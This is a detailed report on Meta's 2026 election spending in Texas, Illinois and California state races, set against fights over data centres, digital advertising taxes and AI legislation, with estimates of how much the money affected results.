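Texas has attracted data centres with cheap electricity and few construction rules. The Texas Tribune (2026) counted 335 in the state and more than 248 on the way. By May, developers of large projects had asked the main grid operator for 439 gigawatts of power, five times the grid's record demand. Data centres accounted for about 89% of that, though energy experts doubt that developers will build them all.

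Texas already had a law on AI, passed in 2025, that prohibits uses such as child pornography, unlawful discrimination and encouraging self-harm. Legislators had done less about data centres, and constituents were complaining. In March, the leaders of both chambers listed the subject for hearings before the 2027 session. Phil King, a Republican senator, said at one hearing, "Everywhere we go, people are asking us about data centers." Dan Patrick, the Republican lieutenant governor, who controlled the Senate's agenda, said he was "all in for AI" but wanted data centres to supply their own power so that other customers' rates would not jump. Such a requirement could make data centres much more expensive to build in Texas.

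Meta has not publicly explained what it wants from the Texas legislature, as Waltens noted. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a nonprofit, told Lee he thought technology companies wanted to prevent any limits, "because once something gets through, it's hard to reverse it".

### The Hood County dispute

Texas cities can use zoning to keep a data centre out, but counties generally can't because they have only the powers the legislature gives them. Developers plan to build nearly half of the state's new data centres outside city limits, according to The Texas Tribune.

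Hood County, a rural area of 62,000 people southwest of Fort Worth, tested those limits. Developers have proposed eight data centres there, on more than 7,600 acres. Residents warned that the largest, Comanche Circle, could use up to a million gallons of water a day. The minutes of a local water board recorded the figure as 150,000. The developer later said that number was wrong and that his three projects together would use less than 50,000 gallons of groundwater. Six of the seven plans that reached the county included no estimate of power use.

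On 10 February, Commissioner Dave Eagle proposed a six-month pause on new industrial development to give the county time to study the effects. Eight hours into the meeting, the county attorney disclosed a letter from Paul Bettencourt, a Republican state senator from Houston. Bettencourt had asked Attorney General Ken Paxton to investigate any county that tried to impose a moratorium. The commissioners then rejected the pause 3–2, the Texas Tribune reported. Bettencourt later said Texas could not let counties create "a crazy patchwork quilt" of regulations. Meta makes the same argument about regulation by the states.

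A second attempt failed 3–2 on 24 February, a week before the primary. KERA's *Hood County rejects second data center moratorium* (2026) reports that a 1999 law gives Hood County alone extra power over development to protect its lake and river. Eagle believed this power covered a pause, but the county's lawyers advised that it probably did not, and the commissioners asked Paxton for an opinion. An earlier opinion made a favourable answer seem unlikely. The Texas Tribune's *Texas counties don't have the power to ban solar farms* (2023) reported that Paxton's temporary replacement had found no specific authority for counties to ban solar farms, although a lawyer for residents pointed out that these opinions have no legal force.

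Many of the people who wanted limits on new data centres were Republicans. On 7 February, the state party's executive committee unanimously adopted a resolution on the subject. Hood County Commissioners' Court's *Resolution on the Establishment of Additional Data Centers* (2026) repeated much of the text and called for a special session of the legislature. Governor Greg Abbott's office did not answer questions about whether he would call one.

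In March the county tightened its own rules instead. Buildings, parking and other structures may now cover only 10% of a site, down from 50%. Developers sued the county twice that spring. In July a judge dismissed a suit that sought automatic approval for two projects (Rivas Valenzuela, 2026, *Hood County judge dismisses lawsuit seeking automatic approval of proposed data centers*). Hill County passed a one-year moratorium, apparently the first in Texas. A developer sued for $100 million, and on 4 June the county replaced the moratorium with a checklist of requirements (Goldenstein, 2026, *Texas county rescinds data center moratorium after lawsuit*).

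The Hood County developers have mostly kept secret which companies would run the sites, and there is no public evidence that Meta is one of them. But a state law that let counties pause construction, or clearly barred them from doing so, would affect every company building such sites in Texas, so Meta had a reason to care who sat in the legislature.

### The twelve candidates

Forge the Future launched its first digital advertisements on 20 February, according to the Houston Chronicle's *Meta launches Texas campaign to get AI-friendly Republicans elected in March primary* (2026). Early voting had begun three days earlier. Waltens found that nearly all the money went through FP1 Strategies, a consulting firm in Virginia, and paid for digital advertising, mail and phone calls.

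| Candidate | Office | Seat | Spending | March primary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kelly Hancock | Comptroller | Acting comptroller since 2025 | $495,000 | Lost |
| Trent Ashby | State Senate | Open | $194,000 | Won |
| David Cook | State Senate | Open | $174,000 | Won |
| Brett Ligon | State Senate | Open | $152,000 | Won |
| Cole Hefner | State House | Incumbent | Nearly $38,000 | Won |
| Cody Harris | State House | Incumbent | Nearly $38,000 | Won |
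| Morgan Meyer | State House | Incumbent | $29,000 | Won |
| Helen Kerwin | State House | Incumbent | $27,000 to $30,000 | Won |
| Pat Curry | State House | Incumbent | $27,000 to $30,000 | Won |
| Caroline Harris Davila | State House | Incumbent | $23,000 | Won |
| Lacey Hull | State House | Incumbent | $21,000 | Won |
| Janie Lopez | State House | Incumbent | Just under $9,000 | Won |

These rounded amounts add up to about $1.23 million, less than 2% of the $65 million. They are about 90% of the $1.36 million the committee spent in all states in the first quarter, according to ProPublica. Observers told Lee in April that they expected technology companies to keep spending in Texas until November, but no later spending there by Forge the Future is known.

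### Why Hancock may have mattered to Meta

Meta's committee spent the most on Hancock, a candidate for comptroller, a post that would not have given him a vote on AI bills. The comptroller collects the state's taxes, forecasts its revenue and awards contracts. The office also decides which data centres qualify for an exemption from state sales tax, which can save a company a great deal of money on computers. Meta has not said whether the exemption was its reason for backing him.

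Hancock, a former state senator, was running to keep a job he had held for less than a year and had never been elected to. His main opponents were Christi Craddick, who sat on the commission that regulates oil and gas, and Don Huffines, whom The Texas Tribune's *Texas primary election results for U.S. Senate, attorney general and more* (2026) described as an "ultraconservative former state senator". Huffines beat Hancock and Craddick without a runoff.

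Texas's size may have made Meta's money less useful. The state has about 20 television markets, and $495,000 buys little advertising across all of them. In a single legislative district, a committee can reach most of the likely primary voters for much less.

### Success by candidate and by dollar

Candidates backed by Meta's committee won 11 of their 12 races (92%), but winners accounted for only about $735,000 of the $1.23 million it spent (60%). The rest was spent on Hancock, the one candidate who lost, on whom the committee spent more than seven times its average for a winner.

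Lee gave a slightly different count in April, saying that 10 of the 11 legislative candidates had won their primaries and one was facing a special election in May. That candidate was almost certainly Ligon. The previous senator, Brandon Creighton, had left mid-term to run the Texas Tech University System, so voters had to fill the rest of his term as well as choose nominees for the next one. Ligon won the March primary, according to The Texas Tribune, so this report counts him as a winner. Not counting him as a winner would lower the win rates to 83% by candidate and 47% by dollar.

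None of the 12 went to a primary runoff in May.

### How many would have won anyway

The 92% win rate is less impressive because the candidates were unlikely to lose. The Texas Tribune reported the morning after the March primaries that nearly every state legislator seeking re-election had won. More than 20 of the 150 House members were leaving, so fewer than 130 were running again. Early results showed three of them losing or trailing and two more apparently heading for runoffs. Even if all five lost, about 96% of the House incumbents who ran would have won their primaries.

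At that 96% rate, a committee that picked eight incumbents at random would have had a 72% chance of seeing all eight win. Forge the Future may have picked harder races than average, since members without opponents need little help. But it spent only about $215,000 supporting the eight House members combined, while Texans for Lawsuit Reform, a Republican fundraising group, spent $424,000 defending one incumbent, Angelia Orr.

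The open Senate seats are better tests of the money's effect because no incumbent was running. But Cook and Ligon both had Patrick's endorsement, which carries a lot of weight in Republican primaries, and both won by wide margins. Meta's money probably made little difference to either result, though it gave the company a connection to Cook, whose district includes Hood County.

Ashby's race was harder. Patrick did not endorse anyone, and Ashby's opponent, Rhonda Ward, had received $2 million from one East Texas businessman, more than ten times Meta's $194,000. Tiffany Muller, president of End Citizens United, a campaign finance group aligned with Democrats, told Lee that spending at the level seen in Texas could be very effective in legislative races in small media markets. Ashby's rural district fits that description, so this is the race where Meta's support is most likely to have helped.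 But he had been in the House since 2013 and would have been a strong candidate without it.

### What the advertisements were about

The Hancock advertisement praised his efforts to keep taxes low and improve education, according to the Houston Chronicle. It did not mention AI or data centres. Taxes and education are safe subjects in any Republican primary, whereas data centres had become contentious among some of the party's activists. Leading the Future, which was spending millions on Texas congressional races, also avoided direct references to AI in an advertisement that Texas Public Radio described in *AI-aligned super PACs are pouring millions into Texas congressional races* (2026).

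An advertisement about taxes can help a candidate win, but it doesn't give the winner a mandate on AI. Voters who supported Hancock because of a tax advertisement were not voting on data centres. Meta gained at most goodwill or access from the winners.

The candidates' records do little to explain why Meta chose them. Ten of the 12 were in the House in 2025, when it passed the state's AI law with very few votes against, so their positions on it hardly set them apart from other Republicans. Hancock was in the Senate at the time, and Ligon, a district attorney from Montgomery County, had no legislative record.

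Committee posts are a more plausible explanation for two of the choices. Meyer chaired the House committee that writes tax law, and Harris chaired the one responsible for water. Both subjects matter to a company that builds data centres. A chair can also delay a bill or keep it from reaching a vote.

Forge the Future also stayed out of the race to succeed Giovanni Capriglione, the retiring Republican who had written the AI law. It was the state's most expensive open House race, and Texans for Lawsuit Reform spent millions on it and appeared to have lost. Avoiding a fight among Republicans fits the cautious strategy that Meta's representatives had described, but it meant Forge the Future had no part in choosing who would replace the legislator most closely associated with AI.

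### The Democratic wave in November

Meta had given its Texas money to Republicans on the assumption, reasonable in March, that they would continue to run the state. *A Flip In The Texas House* (Montoya Coggins, 2026) reports that Democrats flipped every statewide office in November. Huffines therefore lost the race for comptroller, the job Hancock had wanted. Abbott also lost, despite starting the year with $105 million in his campaign fund.

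Democrats also won the House for the first time in more than two decades. *Democrats flip Texas House amid generational wave* (Downey, 2026) reported that they were on course for 83 seats to the Republicans' 67, a gain of 21. Republicans thus lost nearly a quarter of their seats. If the eight House members Meta backed lost at the same rate, about two of them would have been defeated. The number could easily be higher, since Meyer in Dallas, Hull in Houston and Lopez in the Rio Grande Valley all represented areas where Democrats compete.

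Heavy losses among these House members would lower the success rate by candidate much more than the rate by dollar. All three Senate candidates are likely to win in November because their districts are so conservative. If they do and two House members lose, the final rate will be 75% by candidate and about 55% by dollar. If all eight House members lose instead, it will fall to 25% by candidate but only to 42% by dollar, because the House races cost so little.

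Even the House members who kept their seats will be in the minority in January 2027. Meyer and Harris chaired committees in a Republican House, and a Democratic majority has little reason to leave them in charge of tax and water bills. The new governor, Gina Hinojosa, is also a Democrat.

In August, Hunt and McAfee (2026) found in *Austin-area residents are pushing for data center bans* that Democrats and Republicans across Texas were still calling for limits on data centres' use of water and power, while divisions among state leaders held up any action. Republicans kept the Senate, but Vikki Goodwin, the Democrat who defeated Patrick, is due to preside over it. Republican senators were expected to consider new rules to limit her powers. Any bill on data centres will need their votes, so Ashby, Cook and Ligon are likely to be more useful to Meta than the House members it backed.

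## Illinois: four Democratic primaries for the state House

Illinois voted on 17 March, two weeks after Texas, and the candidates Meta backed did much worse there. Meta's Democratic committee, Making Our Tomorrow, supported four candidates for the state House of Representatives, all in Chicago districts. Three lost, including a legislator who had served since 2013. In June the legislature passed a tax on targeted advertising, which is how Meta makes most of its money.

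### What the legislature was considering

On 18 February, the day the Times reported Meta's election plans, Governor JB Pritzker proposed a monthly fee on social media companies. Bloomberg Government's *Pritzker Pitches Social-Media Fee in Illinois Budget Plan* (2026) reported that the fee could apply to Facebook and Instagram and would rise with the number of Illinois users whose data a company collected. Pritzker expected it to raise about $200 million a year for education. Companies would not be allowed to pass the fee on to users.

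His budget also proposed suspending state tax incentives for new data centres for two years, starting on 1 July. Two weeks before the budget, legislators had introduced a broader bill, the POWER Act. The environmental group NRDC supported both measures. Its statement, *Pritzker Announces Two Year Suspension of State Tax Incentives*, describes the bill as a way to limit data centres' effect on household electricity bills, water and the climate. House majority leader Robyn Gabel led the bill in her chamber.

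Meta has a direct interest in Illinois electricity. In June 2025 it signed a 20-year deal with the energy company Constellation for about 1,100 megawatts from the Clinton nuclear plant in central Illinois. The deal begins in 2027, when a state subsidy for the plant runs out. Meta also has a data centre in DeKalb, west of Chicago.

Legislators were also due to consider limits on the algorithms that choose what minors see online, according to Rallies' *Meta Pours $750K into Illinois Primaries Ahead of Social Media Tax Vote*, an automated news summary. In April, Fortune called Illinois the "latest battleground" between OpenAI and Anthropic, as the state considered who should be liable for catastrophes caused by AI. SB 315, the audit bill for the largest AI developers, passed almost unanimously in May, so a few more AI-friendly legislators could not have stopped it.

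The committee's state filings show that it received $750,000 from Meta on 12 February, six days before Pritzker's speech, so the speech did not prompt Meta's spending. But Meta already had reason to expect a state fee, because Chicago had adopted its own fee of 50 cents per user per month in December 2025.

### How the committee divided its money

The state filings list Brian Rice, the Meta vice president who leads META California, as the committee's chair. They show that the committee spent $561,032 between 18 February and 9 March, all of it paid to one firm, Progressive Campaign Solutions. By the end of March the committee had spent $694,332, according to its tax filings. News reports usually cite $750,000, the amount Meta contributed for the state.

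Rallies gives the only known split among all four candidates, and it covers just the first $340,000. Its total for Meta's contribution matches the state filings. If the committee had kept dividing its money in the same proportions until the end of March, it would have spent about $100,000 on Aja Kearney. It reportedly spent $96,000 on her, so the proportions probably changed little. The table's totals for the other three candidates are estimates based on those proportions.

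| District | Meta's candidate | Seat | Early spending | Likely total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12th | Paul Kendrick | Open | $142,000 | About $290,000 | Won, 48% to 24% for the runner-up |
| 13th | Adam Braun | Open | $106,000 | About $215,000 | Lost to Demi Palecek, 43% to 11% |
| 34th | Aja Kearney | Open | $49,000 | $96,000 (reported) | Lost to Cleo Cowley, 59% to 41% |
| 40th | Jaime Andrade | Incumbent | $43,000 | About $90,000 | Lost to Miguel Alvelo-Rivera, 56% to 44% |

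In Chicago, the Democratic primary usually decides who holds the seat. The Chicago Board of Elections counted about 399,000 Democratic ballots and 24,000 Republican ones on primary day.

### Kendrick in the 12th District

Kendrick was running to succeed Margaret Croke, who had given up her seat to run for state comptroller. He won 8,719 votes, twice as many as Litcy Ludvic Kurisinkal, who came second of four candidates.

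He had advantages besides Meta's support. Cozen O'Connor Public Strategies' *Illinois Insights Special Edition* (2026) reported that Croke had endorsed him. He had also worked in the Obama White House and for Pritzker's campaign, according to The Illinoize's *Legislative Primary Results*. Meta probably spent more on him than on anyone else in Illinois, and that may have helped voters get to know him, but his 24-point lead suggests that he would have won anyway.

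Meta's backing does not seem to have become an issue in the race. It is unclear how much Meta gained from the win, since Kendrick had worked to elect the governor who was proposing the social media fee.

### Braun in the 13th District

The 13th District was open because its representative, Hoan Huynh, was running for Congress. Braun, a lawyer and former lobbyist, finished fourth of five candidates with 2,915 votes.

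Most of the money behind him came from the sports-betting industry. American Future, a committee backed by the betting companies DraftKings and FanDuel, was the largest outside spender in the state legislative primaries. Illinois had begun charging 25 cents on each bet the previous year, and the companies wanted legislators who would resist further taxes, according to an In These Times report quoted by Isabel Miller (2026) in *Isabel's afternoon roundup*.

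Rich Miller, founder of the Illinois political newsletter Capitol Fax, reports in his column *Money can't buy me love* (2026) that DraftKings and Meta together spent $474,000 supporting Braun, and DraftKings spent another $310,000 attacking his opponents. Including Braun's own money, about $1.2 million went into his campaign, more than $400 for each vote he received. Palecek, who won with 11,367 votes, had $161,000, or about $14 a vote. Most of what she raised in 2026 came from a committee run by the progressive activist David Hogg.

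The attacks may even have helped Palecek. DraftKings aimed them mainly at James O'Brien, who finished second with 27% and was her closest rival.

This was the only race where a candidate clearly made an issue of Meta's money. In a press release, Palecek's campaign named Making Our Tomorrow and called Mark Zuckerberg a "MAGA billionaire" (The Chicagoland Journal, *Palecek Campaign Targets Braun Over Support from Gambling Interests*, 2026). Palecek said the spending was "everything wrong with our politics" and that she took no money from corporate committees. In the same release, her campaign attacked Braun over DraftKings and his lobbying for a law firm that had listed the company as a client.

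The effect of the attack on Meta is hard to measure. Rich Miller instead credited Palecek's win to her declaration that, as a member of the National Guard, she would not deploy to assist ICE, the federal immigration enforcement agency. Many Chicago Democrats strongly opposed ICE. He also thought Braun's work as a lobbyist had hurt him. But Zuckerberg's friendlier relations with Trump, which helped Meta in Washington, gave Palecek an easy line of attack in a Democratic primary.

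### Kearney in the 34th District

The 34th District runs from the South Side of Chicago along the Indiana border to the Kankakee area. Its representative, Nick Smith, was retiring. Kearney faced Cowley, a campaigner against gun violence whose daughter, Hadiya Pendleton, was shot dead in 2013.

Kearney had $752,000 in support, including $476,000 from DraftKings and $96,000 from Meta. Cowley had about $108,000, more than half of it spent by INCS Action, a group that supports charter schools.

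Cowley still won easily. Rich Miller attributed her win to an effective INCS Action advertisement, her hard work and the help of Elgie Sims, a local state senator. Another local legislator, Marcus Evans, supported Kearney. Miller mentioned Meta only as a source of money.

The alliances in this race had little to do with technology. The Chicago Teachers Union, like Meta, supported Kearney, and it gave her much of the money she raised herself. A few miles north, in the 40th District, the union was trying to defeat Meta's candidate.

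### Andrade in the 40th District

Andrade's defeat was the most surprising for a committee that preferred incumbents. He received 7,246 votes to Alvelo-Rivera's 9,213. DraftKings, Meta and the Common Ground Collective, a group fronted by the Chicago businessman Michael Sacks, spent more than $840,000 supporting him. His own funds and outside support totaled more than $2 million, about eight times his challenger's total. Meta's share was probably less than 5%.

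The Illinoize's *Hammond, Andrade Lose Primaries* reported that House Democrats had also spent heavily to keep Andrade. The money paid for messages that may have backfired. Andrade's campaign portrayed Alvelo-Rivera as a supporter of ICE, although he ran an organisation for day labourers and domestic workers and was well known as an advocate for immigrants. Rich Miller called the portrayal a complete mischaracterisation and said Alvelo-Rivera had enough money to answer it. Alvelo-Rivera also had many volunteers and a well-run campaign.

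Alvelo-Rivera objected to corporate money in general. In These Times, in its report on the DraftKings committee, quoted his promise to tax wealthy corporations and "make sure they know our legislature isn't for sale". He calls for publicly funded elections in his answers to a candidate survey, which appear in Ballotpedia's *Miguel Alvelo Rivera*. He does not mention Meta in either statement.

One of the main groups supporting him, United Working Families, did not either. Its *Statement on the 2026 Primary Election Results* (2026) condemned spending by the AI, cryptocurrency and pro-Israel lobbies and by Sacks. The statement's AI industry example was Think Big, the Democratic arm of Leading the Future, which had spent $2.5 million on two Illinois congressional primaries. Meta's committee was small enough to avoid much of the anger at outside money.

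### How much the record reveals about Meta's money

IPM Newsroom's *Super PAC scorecard*, a public radio summary of outside spending in the primaries, called the result "a dismal showing" for Making Our Tomorrow. Of the candidates the committee supported, 25% won. Winners probably received a larger share of its spending, about 42%, because Kendrick received the most. In Texas, the share of spending that went to winners was lower than the share of candidates who won.

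Neither rate measures how many votes the money gained. Kendrick would probably have won without Meta, and the other three lost by 12, 18 and 32 points. Meta's spending could have moved several hundred votes in each race without changing any of the results. The four races had different opponents and local disputes, so comparing them cannot show how the same candidates would have done without the money.

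American Future, the betting committee, spent more than $2.5 million on ten races and won seven. It lost only the three in which Meta backed the same candidate, and Meta won its only race without American Future. These results can misleadingly suggest that the two companies' money did harm when combined, because the races were not equally hard. Four of American Future's seven winners were incumbents, and another, Fran Hurley, had no opponent on the primary ballot. Andrade, Braun and Kearney were in harder contests.

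The choice of races also explains much of the gap in results between Illinois and Texas. Most of Meta's Texas candidates were incumbents, who rarely lost, while three of its four in Illinois were running for open seats. Incumbents generally did well in Illinois too, though Andrade lost.

Meta's losses show that outside money was not enough to elect these candidates, even in small districts where a few hundred thousand dollars buys a lot of mail and advertising. Pritzker, who had put $5 million into a committee supporting the winner of the US Senate primary, told Rich Miller afterwards, "A whole bunch of money does not a good candidate make." The challengers did not need to match the outside spending as long as they had volunteers, a message that suited the district and enough money to reach voters.

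Even if all four of its candidates had won, Meta might not have gained four reliable votes. Rallies reported that several of them had publicly supported stricter rules for social media and data centres. If so, the committee was probably seeking goodwill from likely winners, as it seems to have done in Texas.

### What happened to the bills

The primaries could not change who voted on Pritzker's proposals, because the winners would not take office until January 2027. Of Meta's four candidates, only Andrade was already a member. If the spending affected the spring session, it did so by encouraging or worrying sitting members.

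There is little sign of that in the tax vote. On 1 June the legislature passed SB 3019, which contained the social media fee Pritzker had proposed in February and added a tax on targeted advertising. According to PwC's *Illinois legislature passes budget bill with new digital taxes* (2026), the tax takes 10% of a company's receipts from targeted advertising services in Illinois if those receipts exceed $1 million a year. A company with $1 billion in such receipts would owe $100 million, more than Meta's entire election budget. The social media fee applies to platforms that collect data from more than 100,000 users in the state.

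Pritzker signed the bill on 16 June, and both measures take effect on 1 January 2027, according to EY (2026) and PwC. Bloomberg Government's *Illinois Governor Approves Taxes on Digital Ads, Social Media* reported that the state expected more than $800 million from the bill's new taxes, which also cover cryptocurrency and prediction markets. The February proposal to tax social media had been expected to raise a quarter of that.

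NetChoice, a trade association that includes Meta, had asked Pritzker to strike out the fee and the advertising tax before signing. It called the fee a near copy of Chicago's, which it had sued to block on 13 March, four days before the primary. According to Bloomberg Government's *NetChoice Files First Case Over Chicago’s Social Media Tax*, NetChoice argues that the city's tax singles out publishers, which the First Amendment restricts, and that companies would face double taxation if every jurisdiction copied it. Chicago says its tax is on firm legal ground. A similar fight over Maryland's tax on digital advertising has lasted five years, so a challenge to the Illinois law could take longer than a legislator's two-year term.

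Technology companies did better on data centres, at least for a few days. The POWER Act and a bill to suspend the tax incentives both stalled in the spring session. The Miami Herald reported that technology companies and labour unions celebrated together. Union members build data centres, and the unions' support probably mattered more to Democratic legislators than Meta's candidates did.

When it became clear that the POWER Act would miss the spring deadline, members of both chambers asked Pritzker to use the state budget to halt the tax breaks "until common-sense guardrails are in place", according to a letter that Capitol News Illinois obtained. Gabel also called for the legislature to adopt Pritzker's proposed pause, the outlet reported. In early June, after the legislature had failed to act, Pritzker ordered the pause himself. Projects approved before July keep their incentives, so the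 order mainly affects companies planning new sites. Bloomberg Government's *Illinois Joins Ohio in Ordering Pause on Data Center Tax Credits* (2026) reported that he would press legislators again on data centres' electricity costs when they returned for a short session in mid-November.

Illinois obtained new child-safety limits on Meta without a vote in the legislature by joining the August settlement over harm to young users. The state will receive up to nearly $768 million, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Meta to Pay up to $17 Billion and Implement Sweeping Child-Safety Reforms*. That is about a thousand times what Meta gave its committee for the Illinois primaries.

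Making Our Tomorrow still had about $2 million at the end of March, but it has no known later spending in Illinois. It had little reason to return to these four districts, where the Democratic nominees were heavy favourites in November. Ballotpedia's *Adam Braun* lists Terry Le as Palecek's Republican opponent. *After the Blue Wave* (Only, 2026) reported that Democrats went on to win nearly every major contest in the state. Palecek and Alvelo-Rivera are therefore very likely to be in the House in January, and Meta, which spent money to keep them out, may then need their votes on data centres.

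## California: the governor's race, the legislature and the fight over technology laws

Meta set aside more election money for California than for any other state, but its own committee, META California, has little known spending. It gave about $1.2 million to help elect Xavier Becerra governor and $602,000 to a housing campaign, together about 9% of its $20 million. Meta had a larger effect on the legislature through California Leads, a separate committee it funded with Google. California Leads spent $17 million, mostly on Democrats who were friendlier to business than their opponents.

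### Why Meta wanted a committee for its home state

The California legislature considered more than 50 bills to regulate AI between December 2024, when its two-year session began, and spring 2026, according to CalMatters (2026), a nonprofit news site that covers state government. The size of the California market probably matters more to Meta than having its headquarters in Menlo Park, because a rule for 39 million Californians can in practice become a national one.

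Meta was also about to lose a governor who had often helped the industry, because term limits prevented Gavin Newsom from running again in 2026. Politico's *‘Woke up the sleeping giant’* (2026) reported that most technology lobbyists saw him as a reliable veto, or at least as someone they could bargain with. The legislature can override a veto with a two-thirds vote in each chamber, but it has not done so for more than four decades. A sympathetic governor can therefore stop a bill that a company has failed to stop in the legislature.

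Unions wanted more AI laws. Lorena Gonzalez, president of the California Federation of Labor Unions, promised two dozen AI bills for 2026. Her group and labour leaders from other states warned Newsom, and anyone else planning to run for president in 2028, that union support would depend on protecting jobs from AI.

Technology companies had mostly stayed out of state legislative elections, while oil and property companies paid for large outside committees. This was partly because of an ugly 2020 campaign over whether Uber's drivers were employees. Uber and similar companies spent more than $200 million on the ballot measure, and the cost and ugliness of the fight put other technology companies off. Robert Singleton of the Chamber of Progress, a trade association that technology companies fund, told Politico that the companies had overcome their reluctance because of the "mountain of legislation",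 Newsom's departure and inaction in Congress.

### The bills Meta fought and the bills it accepted

In 2024 Meta opposed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to guard against catastrophic misuse. The state could have sued a developer that broke the rules and caused serious harm. Meta argued that the bill would discourage companies from releasing models for anyone to download and modify, as Meta was doing with Llama. Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting that it regulated models based on their size and cost rather than how people used them.

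The following year Newsom signed SB 53, the milder law on safety plans and incident reports, which Meta called a positive step.

AB 1064 was the bill that most directly threatened Meta's products in 2025. It would have barred companies from offering children companion chatbots, which simulate friendship or romance, if the chatbots were foreseeably capable of harm such as encouraging suicide or holding sexual conversations. Trade groups that represent Meta lobbied against it. Newsom vetoed it in October 2025, saying its broad wording might amount to a ban on children using such products.

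The same day, he signed SB 243, a narrower bill on the same subject. It requires companies to have a procedure for responding when a user expresses suicidal thoughts, and to remind children every three hours that they are talking to a machine. Users harmed by a violation can sue.

Meta supported AB 1043, which Newsom also signed that day. From January 2027, operating systems and app stores will have to ask for a user's age when someone sets up a device, and pass an age range to apps. Unlike Utah's law, AB 1043 does not require a parent to approve each download. It still gives Meta much of what it wants, because Apple and Google will collect the ages.

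Meta thus accepted duties to publish information and duties that fell mostly on other companies. It resisted liability for what its models do, and its trade groups resisted strict limits on who may use its chatbots. Both failed bills had passed the legislature, so Newsom's veto helped Meta more than a few extra friendly legislators would have.

Data centres became another subject of dispute in 2026. Johnson and Kimelman (2026) reported in *Google and Meta spent big this election cycle* that technology companies had lobbied to shape half a dozen data centre bills.

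### Nearly $30 million in 2025

CalMatters counted $39 million of political spending in California by large technology companies in 2025, including lobbying, campaign money and gifts to nonprofits. Meta accounted for nearly $30 million of that. It gave $20 million to META California and spent at least $4.6 million on lobbying state officials, far more than in any other year since it began lobbying in Sacramento in 2010. CalMatters did not break down the remaining $5 million or so, but it is close to the amount Meta gave California Leads.

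The $30 million overstates Meta's activity in 2025, because META California kept nearly all of its money for the elections. Without that money, Meta's total was about $10 million.

Meta spent nearly four times as much on lobbyists in 2025 as it is known to have spent supporting Becerra in the governor's race.

### $1.2 million for Becerra

Becerra, a Democrat, had been California's attorney general and then President Biden's health secretary. Anastasakos, citing the Times, wrote that META California had spent about $1.2 million supporting him.

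That total is probably the sum of two payments made before the 2 June primary, which come to $1.195 million. SF Standard's *Why Chevron and PG&E are spending millions to boost Becerra* (2026) reported on 1 June that Meta had given $950,000 to a committee supporting Becerra. Washington Examiner's *Tech billionaires line up behind Xavier Becerra in California governor race* (2026) mentioned a contribution of $245,000 in late May.

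The larger figure might already have included the smaller one, in which case Meta must have given about $250,000 more later to reach $1.2 million. In June the San Francisco newspaper El Reportero (2026) put Meta's contributions at roughly $1 million, which fits either explanation. Two separate payments are more likely because they add up to within $5,000 of the Times' total, without a third payment that nobody has reported.

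Meta supported Becerra late and was one of many donors. He had polled in single digits a few weeks before the primary, but by 1 June he was the clear Democratic front-runner, according to SF Standard. Uber gave $1 million to the same committee that received Meta's $245,000. Chevron and McDonald's each gave $500,000 to groups supporting Becerra, according to El Reportero.

A November list from the Fair Political Practices Commission (FPPC, 2026), the state's campaign finance agency, includes only one committee formed to support Becerra. Its top contributors gave $14.05 million. If all of Meta's money for Becerra went to that committee, Meta provided about 9% of that sum. Labour and community health organisations sponsored the committee, so Meta may have supported Becerra alongside unions while paying California Leads to counter their influence in the legislature.

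Becerra finished first in the primary with about 27% of the vote, and Steve Hilton, a Republican, took the other place on the November ballot. Tom Steyer, a Democrat who had put more than $210 million of his own money into the race, did not advance. Meta's $1.2 million was less than 1% of Steyer's contribution, and Becerra's rise had begun before the payments became public, so there is little reason to think Meta decided the result.

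It is also unclear what Meta expected Becerra to do about AI, since none of the reports on its contributions describes a position he has taken on it. His record does not make him an obvious ally. In 2019, as attorney general, he went to court to make Facebook hand over documents for a privacy investigation. In 2024, as health secretary, he issued a rule against discrimination by software, including AI, that hospitals and doctors use in treating patients.

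The most plausible explanation is that Meta wanted good relations with the likely winner. Meta had already backed Becerra when, after the primary, several technology donors who had supported Matt Mahan, the mayor of San José, also gave money to Becerra. Mike Fahey, a political expert, told the Washington Examiner that such donors wanted "a seat at the table" when the next governor made decisions.

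Becerra was the heavy favourite in November. California last elected a Republican governor in 2006, and Democrats unseated several Republican state legislators in the 2026 wave. He has therefore almost certainly won the power to sign or veto the state's next AI bills.

### $602,000 for a housing bond

The FPPC also lists META California as the source of $602,000 for Yes on Proposition 1, the campaign for a bond to pay for affordable housing and homes for veterans. The campaign had no direct connection with AI.

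The campaign was safe for a company to join, as no committee opposing the bond raised enough money to appear on the list. Airbnb and two regional carpenters' councils gave $1 million each. OpenAI and Anthropic gave $500,000 each, although OpenAI's president and Anthropic have funded opposing sides of the election fight over AI rules. Housing is expensive around Meta's headquarters, so its employees could benefit from more building. The gift may also have earned Meta some goodwill among construction unions, which often support new data centres.

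META California spent about $1.8 million on Becerra and the bond, and returned $3 million to Meta in August. After the committee's small costs in 2025, that leaves about $15 million with no publicly reported use. The committee may have kept most of it, or spent some on legislative races.

One possible example is Annalisa Perea, a Fresno city councilmember who won a seat in the Assembly, the legislature's lower house. *Big Tech spending reshapes California Legislature in 2026 election* (Wolffe, 2026) lists her among the candidates supported by "a Meta-funded political action committee" but does not name the committee, which could equally have been California Leads.

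Meta's money also reached legislative races through other organisations. The FPPC lists Meta first among the top donors to the independent expenditure committee of the California Medical Association, a doctors' group. That committee gave $100,000 to a group supporting Sara Deen for the Assembly and $75,000 to one supporting David Penaloza. How much of this came from Meta is unknown, because a committee with many donors does not assign each gift to a particular race. The state's largest teachers' union also helped Deen, so the doctors' support for her is weak evidence of Meta's aims.

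### California Leads

California Leads began in January 2026 with just over $10 million. Meta and Google gave $5 million each, and the venture capital firm of Ron Conway, a longtime Democratic donor, gave the rest. Nathan Click, a veteran adviser to Newsom, helps run the committee. California Leads told Politico that the companies would not choose candidates or shape its strategy.

The committee's stated purpose is to counter unions in the legislature. In most of California this means choosing between Democrats, since the party holds more than two-thirds of the seats in each chamber. A Republican who won one of the few competitive seats would be in a small minority. Wolffe (2026), in *California’s legislative races put tech-backed Democrats and Republican gains to the test*, counted 13 open seats among the Assembly's 80, which gave the committee several chances to influence who won.

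By November, California Leads had spent $17 million, so it must have raised nearly $7 million more after its launch. The FPPC still listed Meta and Google as its top donors. If the two companies continued to give equal amounts, Meta paid for about $8 million of the spending. That would be more than four times META California's known election spending, and none of it would count towards the $65 million.

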